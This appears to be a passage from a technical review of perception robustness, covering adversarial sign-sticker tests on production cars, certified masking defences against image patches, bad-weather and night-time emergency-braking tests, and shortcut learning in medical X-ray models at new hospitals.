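Wang and colleagues tested how well published sign attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and called them C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

The researchers reproduced three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, and two later ones, SIB and FTE. All three were hiding attacks, which use stickers to try to stop a system from recognising a real sign. The researchers prepared each attack on two public detectors, which gave six attacks for each of the five combinations of car and sign, or 30 in total.

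The researchers tested every attack three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it. The test did not measure whether the car braked.

All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed every time. The other two succeeded every time, and both made C2 miss a stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original studies. The earlier results also did not predict which attack would work best. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but never succeeded against the cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

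### Why hiding a sign from a car is difficult

This may be partly because most of the cars remember signs. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign in every trial, and C1 never did.

With this kind of memory, one moment of correct recognition is enough to defeat a hiding attack. Suppose the car's approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to recognise and store a sign, and that the attack works in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach as

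hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An attack that works 80% of the time in each of five stretches would succeed in only 33% of approaches. Fake signs have the opposite advantage, because the car only has to accept one once:

fake-sign success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

A fake sign that works only 20% of the time in each of the five stretches would succeed in 67% of approaches.

The researchers then repeated the attacks in a white-box setting, with printed signs and public detectors, and calculated both the average success over all distances and the estimated success against a car with memory:

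| Hiding attack | Average over distances | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. A car with memory would almost certainly recognise and store the sign at the greater distance. The same reasoning applies to the 2017 stop-sign stickers, which failed in about 15% of the frames from the moving vehicle.

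But memory cannot explain all the results. Every attack on C1 failed even though it had no such memory, and both successful attacks were against C2, which had it. The cars' models may differ too much from the public detectors for the attacks to transfer. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the commercial systems, so they leave the causes open.

The formula for hiding may also exaggerate the effect of memory, because it treats the stretches as independent. If bright sunlight made an attack fail throughout 20% of approaches, and the attack worked throughout the rest, its success rate would be 80% in each stretch and also 80% across whole approaches, not the 33% that the formula gives.

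The low test speed probably helped the cars. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and about 2 seconds at 30 mph. If it needs one second to store a sign and the attack works 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives the attack a success rate of about 25% at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. The results therefore do not show that hiding attacks would fail as often in normal traffic.

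The researchers did not try fake signs on the cars, so the results don't show how the cars would respond to them. In transfer tests on public detectors, they estimated that against a system with memory, SIB's fake signs would succeed 64.2% of the time and its hiding attack 12.4%.

### How realistic attacks on medical images are

The evidence from road signs does not easily apply to hospitals. Anyone can walk up to a stop sign, but a scan normally goes from the scanner to the model through the hospital's own network. To add a patch, an attacker would have to change the file in transit or place an object on the patient that shows up in the scan, which a radiographer might notice. Someone with access to the files would have no reason to change only a small square, and might be able to alter the model's result or the written report directly.

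An experimenter who pastes a patch into stored X-rays and knows the model's weights is assuming that an attacker would have a great deal of access. This assumption is most realistic when whoever submits the image benefits from the model's answer, as when a clinic sends scans to an insurer to justify a payment. In other settings, a high attack success rate would show that the model is fragile but would not measure the risk to patients. Kimhi and colleagues mention medicine only as a field for future work on patch placement.

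### Adversarial training and its limits

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly search for changes that fool the model and train it to give the correct label despite them. Wu and colleagues did this with their rectangular attack. The model learns to resist the patches the search finds, but a different or more thorough search may find others that fool it.

Kimhi and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had been trained to resist small changes across the whole image rather than patches. At random positions, the large "plate" patch fooled it on 36% of images, compared with 39% for the standard network. The difference was larger for the 25 × 25 version, which fooled the adversarially trained network on 11% of images and the standard one on 19%. The ready-made patches were not designed for this network, so an attacker who designed one for it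 might do better.

The usual objection to defences tested only against known attacks is that attackers who know how a defence works can adapt to it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that adaptive attacks routinely break such defences. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no patch of a given size can change a model's answer on certain images.

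### Why masks can provide a proof

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, proposed a certified defence that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks and compares the model's answers. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks must be large and close enough together for at least one of them to cover it completely. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

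m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of 32 × 32, which is 2% of the image, a grid of 6 × 6 masks with s = 33 is enough. Each mask is then 64 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the image.

Suppose that the model classifies the original image correctly under every possible pair of these 36 masks, including pairs in which both masks are in the same place. Now an attacker adds a patch. Under the mask that covers it completely, the image is identical to the original image under the same mask, so the model must give the correct answer. The attacker may control the answers under all the other masks. PatchCleanser deals with this as follows:

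1. **It applies each mask separately.** If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. At least one of them is correct, so all of them must be.
2. **If the answers disagree, it checks each minority answer** by keeping the mask that produced it and adding every second mask in turn. If all the answers still agree with the minority answer, PatchCleanser returns it. A wrong answer cannot pass this check. Either the first mask already covers the patch, in which case the answer was correct, or one of the second masks does, and the correct answer appears and breaks the agreement.
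3. **If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.** A correct minority answer from the mask that covers the patch would have passed, because every second mask would have left it unchanged. The correct answer must therefore be the majority one.

The defence can recover the correct answer even when most masks produce a wrong one. Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the model answer "speed limit" under 35 masks, and the one remaining mask covers the patch, so the model answers "stop". The defence returns "stop" because that answer passes the check.

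This recovery is not guaranteed if the model is correct on the original image under every single mask but not under every pair. A patch still cannot make all 36 answers agree on a wrong label, so the defender can detect a disagreement, but the second round might reject the correct answer.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that meet the condition for every pair of masks. It is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, whatever the pattern or position of the patch, as long as the attacker respects the limits on its size and shape. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser achieved the following results:

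| What the attacker may add | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% of the image | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% of the image | 59.0% |
| One square, 25% of the image | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two results come from only 500 images. The defence hardly affected accuracy on images without a patch, which was 83.9% with masks for a 2% patch and 84.8% without the defence. But the guarantee covers only the kind of patch the defender prepared for. Defending against several stickers, like those on the stop sign in 2017, would require masks for every combination of positions.

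The repeated predictions also take time. The version with 36 masks needed 672 milliseconds per image on the researchers' hardware, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. A version with fewer and larger masks needed 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the predictions in parallel or checking only some video frames. A later defence, *PatchCURE* (2023), can apply the masks to a network's intermediate features instead of the image, so it doesn't have to repeat the earlier calculations for each mask.

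In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim higher certified accuracy with less computation. Their defence uses a single round of masks that covers every possible patch position k times. If the model's predictions on the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the defence returns that class. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image.

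This rule seems to leave a gap. With k = 6, the six masks that cover the patch might produce "stop", while the attacker makes six others produce "give way" and the rest "speed limit". Both "stop" and "give way" would then appear exactly six times. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but that does not by itself prove that the vote returns the correct class. Xiang and colleagues also tested an earlier defence that uses one round of masks and guarantees only that the defender can detect an attack. It reached a similar 74.3%. Until someone checks the proof independently, it is not safe to compare 75.5% with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

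### Certificates for images in use

PatchCleanser's certificate requires the correct label and an unaltered image, so developers can calculate it for a test set but not for a new picture from a car's camera. For a new picture, they could instead check whether the model's own answer survives every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if the unaltered image was certified, a successfully attacked version always fails this check, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the model's answer to the patched image.

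Zhou and colleagues' own method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once to distinguish clean images from patched ones. It can certify the recovered label even if the image already contains a patch. They report a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. These patches are much smaller than those in most of the PatchCleanser tests, and the proof assumes that every input is a clean image with at most one such patch added.

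### Certified masking on traffic signs

Results on ImageNet do not predict how well masking works for road signs. Saxena and colleagues tested the masking defense PatchCleanser on photographs of German signs, against patches covering up to 2.4% of the image. Without special training, a ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of only 4.8%, although it classified 99.2% of the unaltered signs correctly.

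A single mask can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from a 50 or an 80. In a smaller network, masks near the edge of the image caused an error rate of about 3%, while the four over the centre caused 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

The researchers then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra training on masks near the centre. The ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Occlusion augmentation helped little against real occluders in IRUO, but this test used exactly the same masks used in training.

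Training also determined whether the defence helped against actual patches. On patched images, PatchCleanser lowered the normally trained ResNet-50's score from 76.6% to 74.6%. After training with masks, the defended network scored 85.7%. These patches targeted the undefended networks, so an attacker who accounted for the defence might lower that score, though not below the certified 60.0% for patches within the size limit.

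The study does not show how the trained network recognises a speed limit when a mask covers most of the digits. It may use the parts that remain visible, or it may have learned a shortcut from other features of the photographs. In either case the certificate would be valid for the test images, but a shortcut might not work on signs in another country or with another camera. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches on 2,000 images and trained each network once. They leave tests with printed stickers to future work.

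## Tests of driving perception: datasets, simulators and test tracks

Fog, darkness and parked vans limit what a car's cameras can see on ordinary journeys, even when nobody attacks the cameras. The cheapest way to measure their effect is to run a model on recorded images, which shows whether it finds the objects but not whether a car would have braked in time. Simulators also test how the car reacts, but their streets and weather are artificial. On a test track, a production car drives towards a dummy, so a perception error can cause a collision, but most track studies cover only a few cars and a few runs.

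### Recorded images of bad weather

*ACDC* (2021) introduced a dataset of real street images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. Each condition has 400 training images and 500 test images, according to *BTSeg* (2023). Earlier datasets contained few such images. Only 1,346 of the 10,000 labelled images in the driving dataset BDD100K showed any of the four conditions, so a model could do well overall while failing in fog.

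ACDC pairs each bad-weather picture with one of about the same place in clear weather, which helps annotators label areas that fog or darkness hides. The pairs don't directly show how much bad weather lowers a model's score, because the original release had labels only for the bad-weather pictures, and moving cars and pedestrians will differ between the two. Comparing scores on ACDC with scores on a separate clear-weather dataset mixes the effect of the weather with that of different streets and cameras.

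The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union, which applies the measure used for boxes to the pixels of each class and averages the results across classes. This mean can hide a dangerous failure. With 19 classes, if the score for "person" falls from 80% to 42%, the mean drops by only 2 points.

Because bad conditions can occur together, *BTSeg* uses a second test set, ACG, whose 922 images include mixed conditions such as rain at night.

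### Artificial corruptions for several sensors

Many driving systems use both cameras and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C apply the idea of ImageNet-C to both sensors by adding 27 types of corruption to two established driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. *RoboFusion* (2024) notes that only the validation data contain the corruptions, so detectors are not trained on them.

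The main score is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. On KITTI, evaluators vary the confidence threshold and take the precision at 40 evenly spaced levels of recall:

average precision = (precision at recall 1/40 + precision at recall 2/40 + … + precision at recall 40/40) / 40

The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes. If a detector finds at most half of the pedestrians, with a precision of 90% up to that point, its average precision is 45%, because precision counts as zero at the recall levels it never reaches. Like the AUROC, the mAP covers all thresholds, so a good score in fog doesn't prove that the car's usual threshold still works there.

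*DepthFusion* (2025) tested a detector that combines lidar and cameras on nuScenes-C. On average, corruption lowered its mAP by 6.7 points, to 63.1%. Weather lowered it by less than 3 points, so the other corruptions must have caused a larger loss than the average. These include missing data and errors in aligning the two sensors in time or space. A combined detector must match each object in the camera image with the right lidar points, and misalignment can cause mismatches even in clear weather.

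An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), divides a detector's average score on corrupted data by its score on clean data. The *DepthFusion* detector averages 63.1 on corrupted data and scores 69.8 on clean data, a ratio of 90%. Like the robustness gap, this ratio can favour a weak detector.

Neither figure shows how much each sensor contributed. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for measuring this, in which researchers can block the camera, radar or lidar by a controlled amount and repeat the test exactly.

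### Partly hidden pedestrians

A pedestrian detector's miss rate depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often several detectors trained on street images missed pedestrians with visible joints and pedestrians with hidden ones. Hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or ankle, raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose.

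Parked cars tend to hide the legs, the part that matters most, and leave the head and shoulders visible. The figures do not prove that detectors rely on the legs themselves, because someone with hidden ankles may have more of their body covered than someone with a hidden ear, and the comparison is between different people in different scenes. The detectors also missed more people who had their legs together, a posture that often means someone is waiting at a crossing.

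Pedestrians can also hide one another. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) counts misses separately for people behind objects, people behind other people, and people behind both. This distinction is useful because a car that misses someone at the back of a group will probably still brake for the people in front, while a car that misses a child between two parked vans has no one else to brake for.

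Partial occlusion also affects finished cars. Before revising its safety ratings for 2026, the European consumer programme Euro NCAP tried small variations of its standard tests on four vehicles. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues report that some systems that scored high on the standard tests intervened much less when an object or vehicle partly hid a pedestrian. For some, a few traffic cones beside the road were enough to cause this drop.

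### Water and dirt on the lens

A drop on the lens can blur or cover the same part of every frame until something removes it. *WoodScape* (2019) presents a dataset from cameras around the car, which it describes as more exposed than the front camera behind the windscreen. It distinguishes opaque soiling, typically mud or dust, from transparent soiling such as water or ice, although water can also make part of the picture opaque.

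*Let's Get Dirty* (2019) gives an example of a single large drop badly disrupting both object detection and segmentation. Collecting many real dirty images is tedious, so the researchers trained a network to add artificial dirt to clean ones.

In track tests, simulated rain impaired driver-assistance systems more than a dirty windscreen did. In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove cars with automatic emergency braking towards a stationary vehicle while a device sprayed water on the windscreen. According to AAA's *Rained Out*, the cars crashed in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Cars with lane-keeping systems crossed the lane markings in 69% of runs. A windscreen stamped with insects, dirt and water made only minor differences to performance. The cars are now at least five years old, and the test provides little evidence about the exposed cameras at the sides and rear.

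### What each sensor loses

Car makers combine sensors because the same conditions do not affect them all equally.

| | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast, then whole objects | Loses little | Receives false echoes from droplets and loses range |
| Glare | Loses detail in overexposed areas | Not affected | Usually affected little |
| Darkness | Loses detail outside the headlamp beam | Not affected | Not affected |
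| Object behind a van | Cannot see it | Mostly blocked | Cannot see it |

A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlamps. Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so they work in the dark. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, far larger than a fog droplet, so most of the signal passes through fog. Lidar uses light, which the droplets scatter. Radar measures distance and speed well, but its picture is coarse, so it has difficulty telling a pedestrian from a post or separating two objects close together.

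Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, mounted a production camera and radar on the same car and compared their measurements with precise satellite positions as the car approached other vehicles. At night the camera detected its targets much less often and measured their distance and speed less accurately. Darkness had no significant effect on the radar. Neither sensor could detect crossing cars early enough, because both had a limited view to the side. The researchers did not test fog or rain.

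### Pedestrian braking at night

In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 approached a dummy at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting. The dummy crossed the road at 5 km/h. AAA had run the same test on earlier versions of these cars in 2019. It also repeated the night runs with the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective clothing that American road workers wear. The table shows the runs in which the car avoided the dummy:

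| Car | 2019 test | 2025 test, ordinary clothing | 2025 test, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With ordinary clothing, the total rose from none in 2019 to 12 of 20. Progress between these dates was uneven. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, tested 23 cars at night, and more than half failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late (Fortune, 2022).

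The Accord's runs show how a short delay in detection leads to a collision. When it braked 8.9 or 9.9 metres from the dummy, it stopped more than a metre short. When it braked at 5.9 metres, it hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers the 3 metres between braking at 8.9 metres and braking at 5.9 metres in about 0.3 seconds.

Occlusion also shortens the time a car has to recognise a pedestrian. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 1.5 metres from the car's path, at the dummy's walking speed, reaches that path in 1.1 seconds. The car travels 12 metres in that time. If it must start braking 8.9 metres before the point where they would collide, it has about 0.3 seconds to recognise the pedestrian.

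The Tesla's result depended partly on the driver. The car issued a warning about 25 metres from the dummy, and the test driver released the accelerator, as the procedure required. This slowed the car through regenerative braking, and the emergency brakes engaged only in the last 4 metres. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the emergency brakes never engaged, and the car hit it in two of five runs, at about 26 km/h. The results in either condition might have been worse if the driver had ignored the warning.

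### Why reflective clothing can make things worse

High-visibility clothing hardly changed the total number of collisions avoided at night, which went from 12 to 13, but the Malibu did better with it and the Accord stopped responding altogether. With five runs per condition, chance could explain the difference in the Accord's avoided collisions.

Results from another Honda make it more likely that the effect is real. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small 2023 SUVs for the IIHS in 167 runs, also at 40 km/h. They varied the dummy's clothing and the lighting at the crossing. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs.

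IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy. These are some of the results with low beams, where 20 lux is the lighting that US authorities recommend for crossings:

| Car and lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
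| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The strips followed the limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. With the strips on, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down in any run. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape, but they could not check this without access to the software. High beams helped more consistently. When the dummy wore black on an unlit road, high beams raised the speed reduction from 0% to 40% in the Honda and from 30% to 68% in the Mazda.

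The CR-V had earned the second-highest grade in the IIHS night test, where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to tune their systems too narrowly.

Perez and colleagues also caution that manufacturers train their systems to recognise real people, and that nobody can guarantee a dummy with a changed appearance still looks like a person to the sensors. Some of the failures may therefore occur only with dummies. But the Subaru and the Camry coped with the same kind of target, so the problem can be overcome.

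Newer cars still have this weakness. In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC tested six current models in the dark, and ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026) reports that reflective clothing caused late braking or none at all. *Neue Notbremsassistenten übersehen Kinder in Warnkleidung* (Wietlisbach, 2026) adds that the systems had particular trouble with children.

### Fog, rain and low sun

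ADAC had already tested six cars in bad weather in the spring of 2026, in a hall that can produce fog, heavy rain and a dazzling low sun. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards a crossing dummy and towards a stationary car with its rear lights on. ADAC ran each scenario two or three times. Interia's *Ważny system zawodzi przy złej pogodzie* lists the overall scores:

| Car | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|
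| Mercedes-Benz CLA | Camera and radar | 92% |
| Nio EL6 | Cameras, radar and lidar | 88% |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras | 78% |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo camera | 77% |

The Volkswagen T-Roc scored 65% and the BYD Seal 38%. Dense fog was the hardest condition, and most cars neither recognised the pedestrian nor reacted to the stationary vehicle, though the Mercedes was the exception. Even the Nio, which has lidar, failed almost completely when visibility was below 20 metres, according to 24tv.ua's *В яких авто системи безпеки не працюють в дощ та туман*.

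The low speed makes these failures more serious, because the car still had time to brake after the dummy became visible. At 30 km/h, a car takes 2.4 seconds to cover 20 metres, and at the deceleration AAA recorded, about 1 g, it can stop in 3.5 metres. At 70 km/h, it would need almost 20 metres to stop, even on a dry road with no delay in braking.

Origo's *Ködben, esőben szenvednek a gyalogosfelismerők* (2026) reports that the Tesla recognised the pedestrian in all conditions but several times failed to react. The Mercedes once began to brake, then released the brakes and hit the dummy. These runs would have counted as successes in a test of the detector alone.

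The Subaru warned the driver that visibility was too poor and switched its system off in a controlled way. The BYD hardly reacted in heavy rain and dense fog and gave no warning that its system was impaired.

False alarms received less attention. Vezess' *"Megvakul" a legtöbb modern autó, ha ez történik* (2026) mentions that the Mercedes also braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist. In AutoWeek's *Rijhulpsystemen veel onbetrouwbaarder bij slecht weer*, the Belgian motoring journalist Brecht Vanhaelewyn objects that such tests never measure false alarms, which lead drivers to ignore warnings and can cause rear-end collisions. A car could improve its score in a collision test by braking when there is no obstacle.

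### Whether cameras are enough

Tesla's reliance on cameras is the best-known position in a long dispute about sensors. The two cars without radar or lidar finished ahead of the Volkswagen and the BYD in ADAC's bad-weather test, which supports Tesla's approach. According to NHTSA, the 2026 Model Y was also the first vehicle to pass new US government tests of driver assistance, including pedestrian braking. Lidar adds considerable cost and does not guarantee good results in fog, as the Nio's results show.

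Radar does not guarantee that a car will avoid a collision either. Two of the three SUVs in the IIHS study had radar, so at least one of the two that kept hitting the dummy had it too.

An extra sensor helps only if the software uses it well. Suppose a camera misses 10% of pedestrians in some condition, radar misses 20%, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses 2%, but it also brakes for false alarms from both. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian misses 28%, more than with the camera alone. Real systems use more elaborate rules, but they still have to trade missed pedestrians against false alarms.

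Critics of the camera-only approach argue that several cameras in the same fog tend to fail together, while radar can still measure the distance to an obstacle. The best car in ADAC's test had both cameras and radar. The Tesla could not avoid every collision in fog, although it always warned the driver. A US inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software also concerns poor visibility.

ADAC's scores cannot show whether radar helps, because the cars also differ in software, brakes and tuning. A fair test would compare the same car with and without radar, after its developers had tuned both versions. The results do show that a buyer cannot infer a car's performance in fog from its list of sensors. The case for adding a sensor that fails in different conditions from the others is stronger when there is no human driver to take over, because a warning is then not enough.

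### What simulated weather leaves out

Artificial fog changes the pixels of a stored picture, but in real fog the camera would also have adjusted its exposure, and real rain adds reflections on the road and spray from other vehicles. When a test covers several sensors, the simulated weather must also affect the camera and the lidar consistently. If the fog is thick in the image but thin in the lidar data, the test will exaggerate the benefit of combining the two sensors.

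Physical simulations also have gaps. *SoilingNet* (2019) criticises an experiment in which water dripped onto a lens, because real raindrops hit a lens hard and splash. AAA's spray covered the windscreen but did not put rain between the car and the obstacle. ADAC's hall fills the air with fog or rain, but it covers only about 1,600 square metres and has no traffic, and the cars drove slowly.

Euro NCAP asks manufacturers for data from real roads. Since 2026, variations on the standard tests, including rain, fog, dirt and glare, have counted for about 10% of its score for frontal and lane-departure collisions. According to Palao and colleagues, manufacturers must show that a function remains available in bad weather, although it may perform somewhat worse. Euro NCAP can check some conditions on the track, such as darkness and partial occlusion, but it does not plan track tests for rain, fog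 or sun glare. ADAC cited this reliance on manufacturers' data as a reason for running its own test.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting their control software, without more accurate sensors. Their experiment supports this only for the variations they could test on a track. They expect weather and changes in appearance, which they did not test, to have a significant effect on perception.

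## Retrospective studies of medical image models at new sites, scanners and times

Researchers mostly study image drift in medicine with archived images. A carmaker can drive the same car past the same dummy in clear air and then in fog, but hospitals cannot scan every patient twice, because this takes time and, with X-rays, exposes people to unnecessary radiation. In a retrospective study, researchers run a finished model on stored images from another hospital, scanner or year and compare its predictions with the recorded diagnoses. They then try to attribute any loss of accuracy to the patients, to how common the disease is, or to how staff took the images.

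### Why the causes are hard to separate

Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonias in patients under 60 and 70% in older patients. At the original hospital, 80% of the pneumonia patients are under 60, so the model's sensitivity is 86%. At a new hospital only 20% are under 60, and its sensitivity is 68%. To find out how much of the 18-point loss comes from age, researchers can reweight the original results to the new hospital's age mix:

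0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

Age accounts for 12 points. The other 6 may come from the scanner, the severity of the disease or another difference between the hospitals. Matching serves the same purpose: researchers pick patients from both hospitals so that the two groups have the same ages.

Both methods work only for characteristics that the hospitals recorded, and only if the groups overlap. If one scanner serves the emergency department and another serves the wards, weighting cannot separate the effect of the scanner from that of the patients.

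A change in disease prevalence alone (label shift) does not alter a model's sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model clears) or AUROC, so it cannot explain a lower AUROC at a new hospital. But it does change the model's average score, and a new scanner can change that score in the same way.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use resampling to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images. They estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resample the original images to match it, and compare them with the new images again. They attribute the difference to prevalence if it disappears and to a change in the images if it persists.

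The researchers tested this method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the right answers. With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified 95% of changes in prevalence alone and 85% of cases where both prevalence and the images had changed. It cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, since both alter the images.

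To isolate the effect of scanner settings, researchers have to image the same tissue repeatedly with different settings. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* (2025) is a protocol for doing this with human breast tissue outside the body, where radiation is not a concern.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, or on both, and tested each version on new images. The table shows the AUROCs:

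| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Comparing scores within a column is fairest because the test images are the same. On Mount Sinai's images, the network trained at NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH's images, the network trained at Mount Sinai scored only 0.033 lower than the one trained at NIH.

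In the best-known result, the AUROC of the network trained on both collections fell from 0.931 to 0.815 when it was tested on images from Indiana. This drop exaggerates how much worse the network became at recognising pneumonia. The network's AUROC was 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, both lower than in Indiana.

The network scored high on the mixed test set because recognising the hospital helped it rank the images. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A random positive and a random negative image therefore usually came from different hospitals, and knowing which hospital each came from was enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone achieved an AUROC of 0.861.

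A second network correctly identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that radiographers place in the corner to mark left or right, but removing it would not have hidden the source. Of the 49 regions in an NIH image, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A model trained at a single hospital can use similar clues. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used equipment from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

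Zech and colleagues then used matched sampling to test whether the difference in prevalence caused the shortcut. They assembled groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only where the pneumonia patients came from, keeping the overall prevalence at 5%:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
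| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal across hospitals, the hospital an image came from no longer helped prediction, and the model performed almost as well in Indiana as on the internal test. A developer who looked only at the internal test would have chosen the first model, which did worst in Indiana.

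The experiment is good evidence that unequal prevalence inflated the internal scores. It is weaker evidence that balancing the data improves results elsewhere, because the Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the models' 95% confidence intervals on that set overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and 0.552 to 0.730 for the first model).

The study also does not show why the natural collections differed, because patients, equipment and labelling all changed together. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and its labels counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

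### COVID-19 models that used markers and posture

Two years later, many developers of COVID-19 models took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, which others had collected from publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of people without the disease. An image's source then predicts its label perfectly. Reweighting the images cannot fix this, because neither source includes patients both with and without COVID-19.

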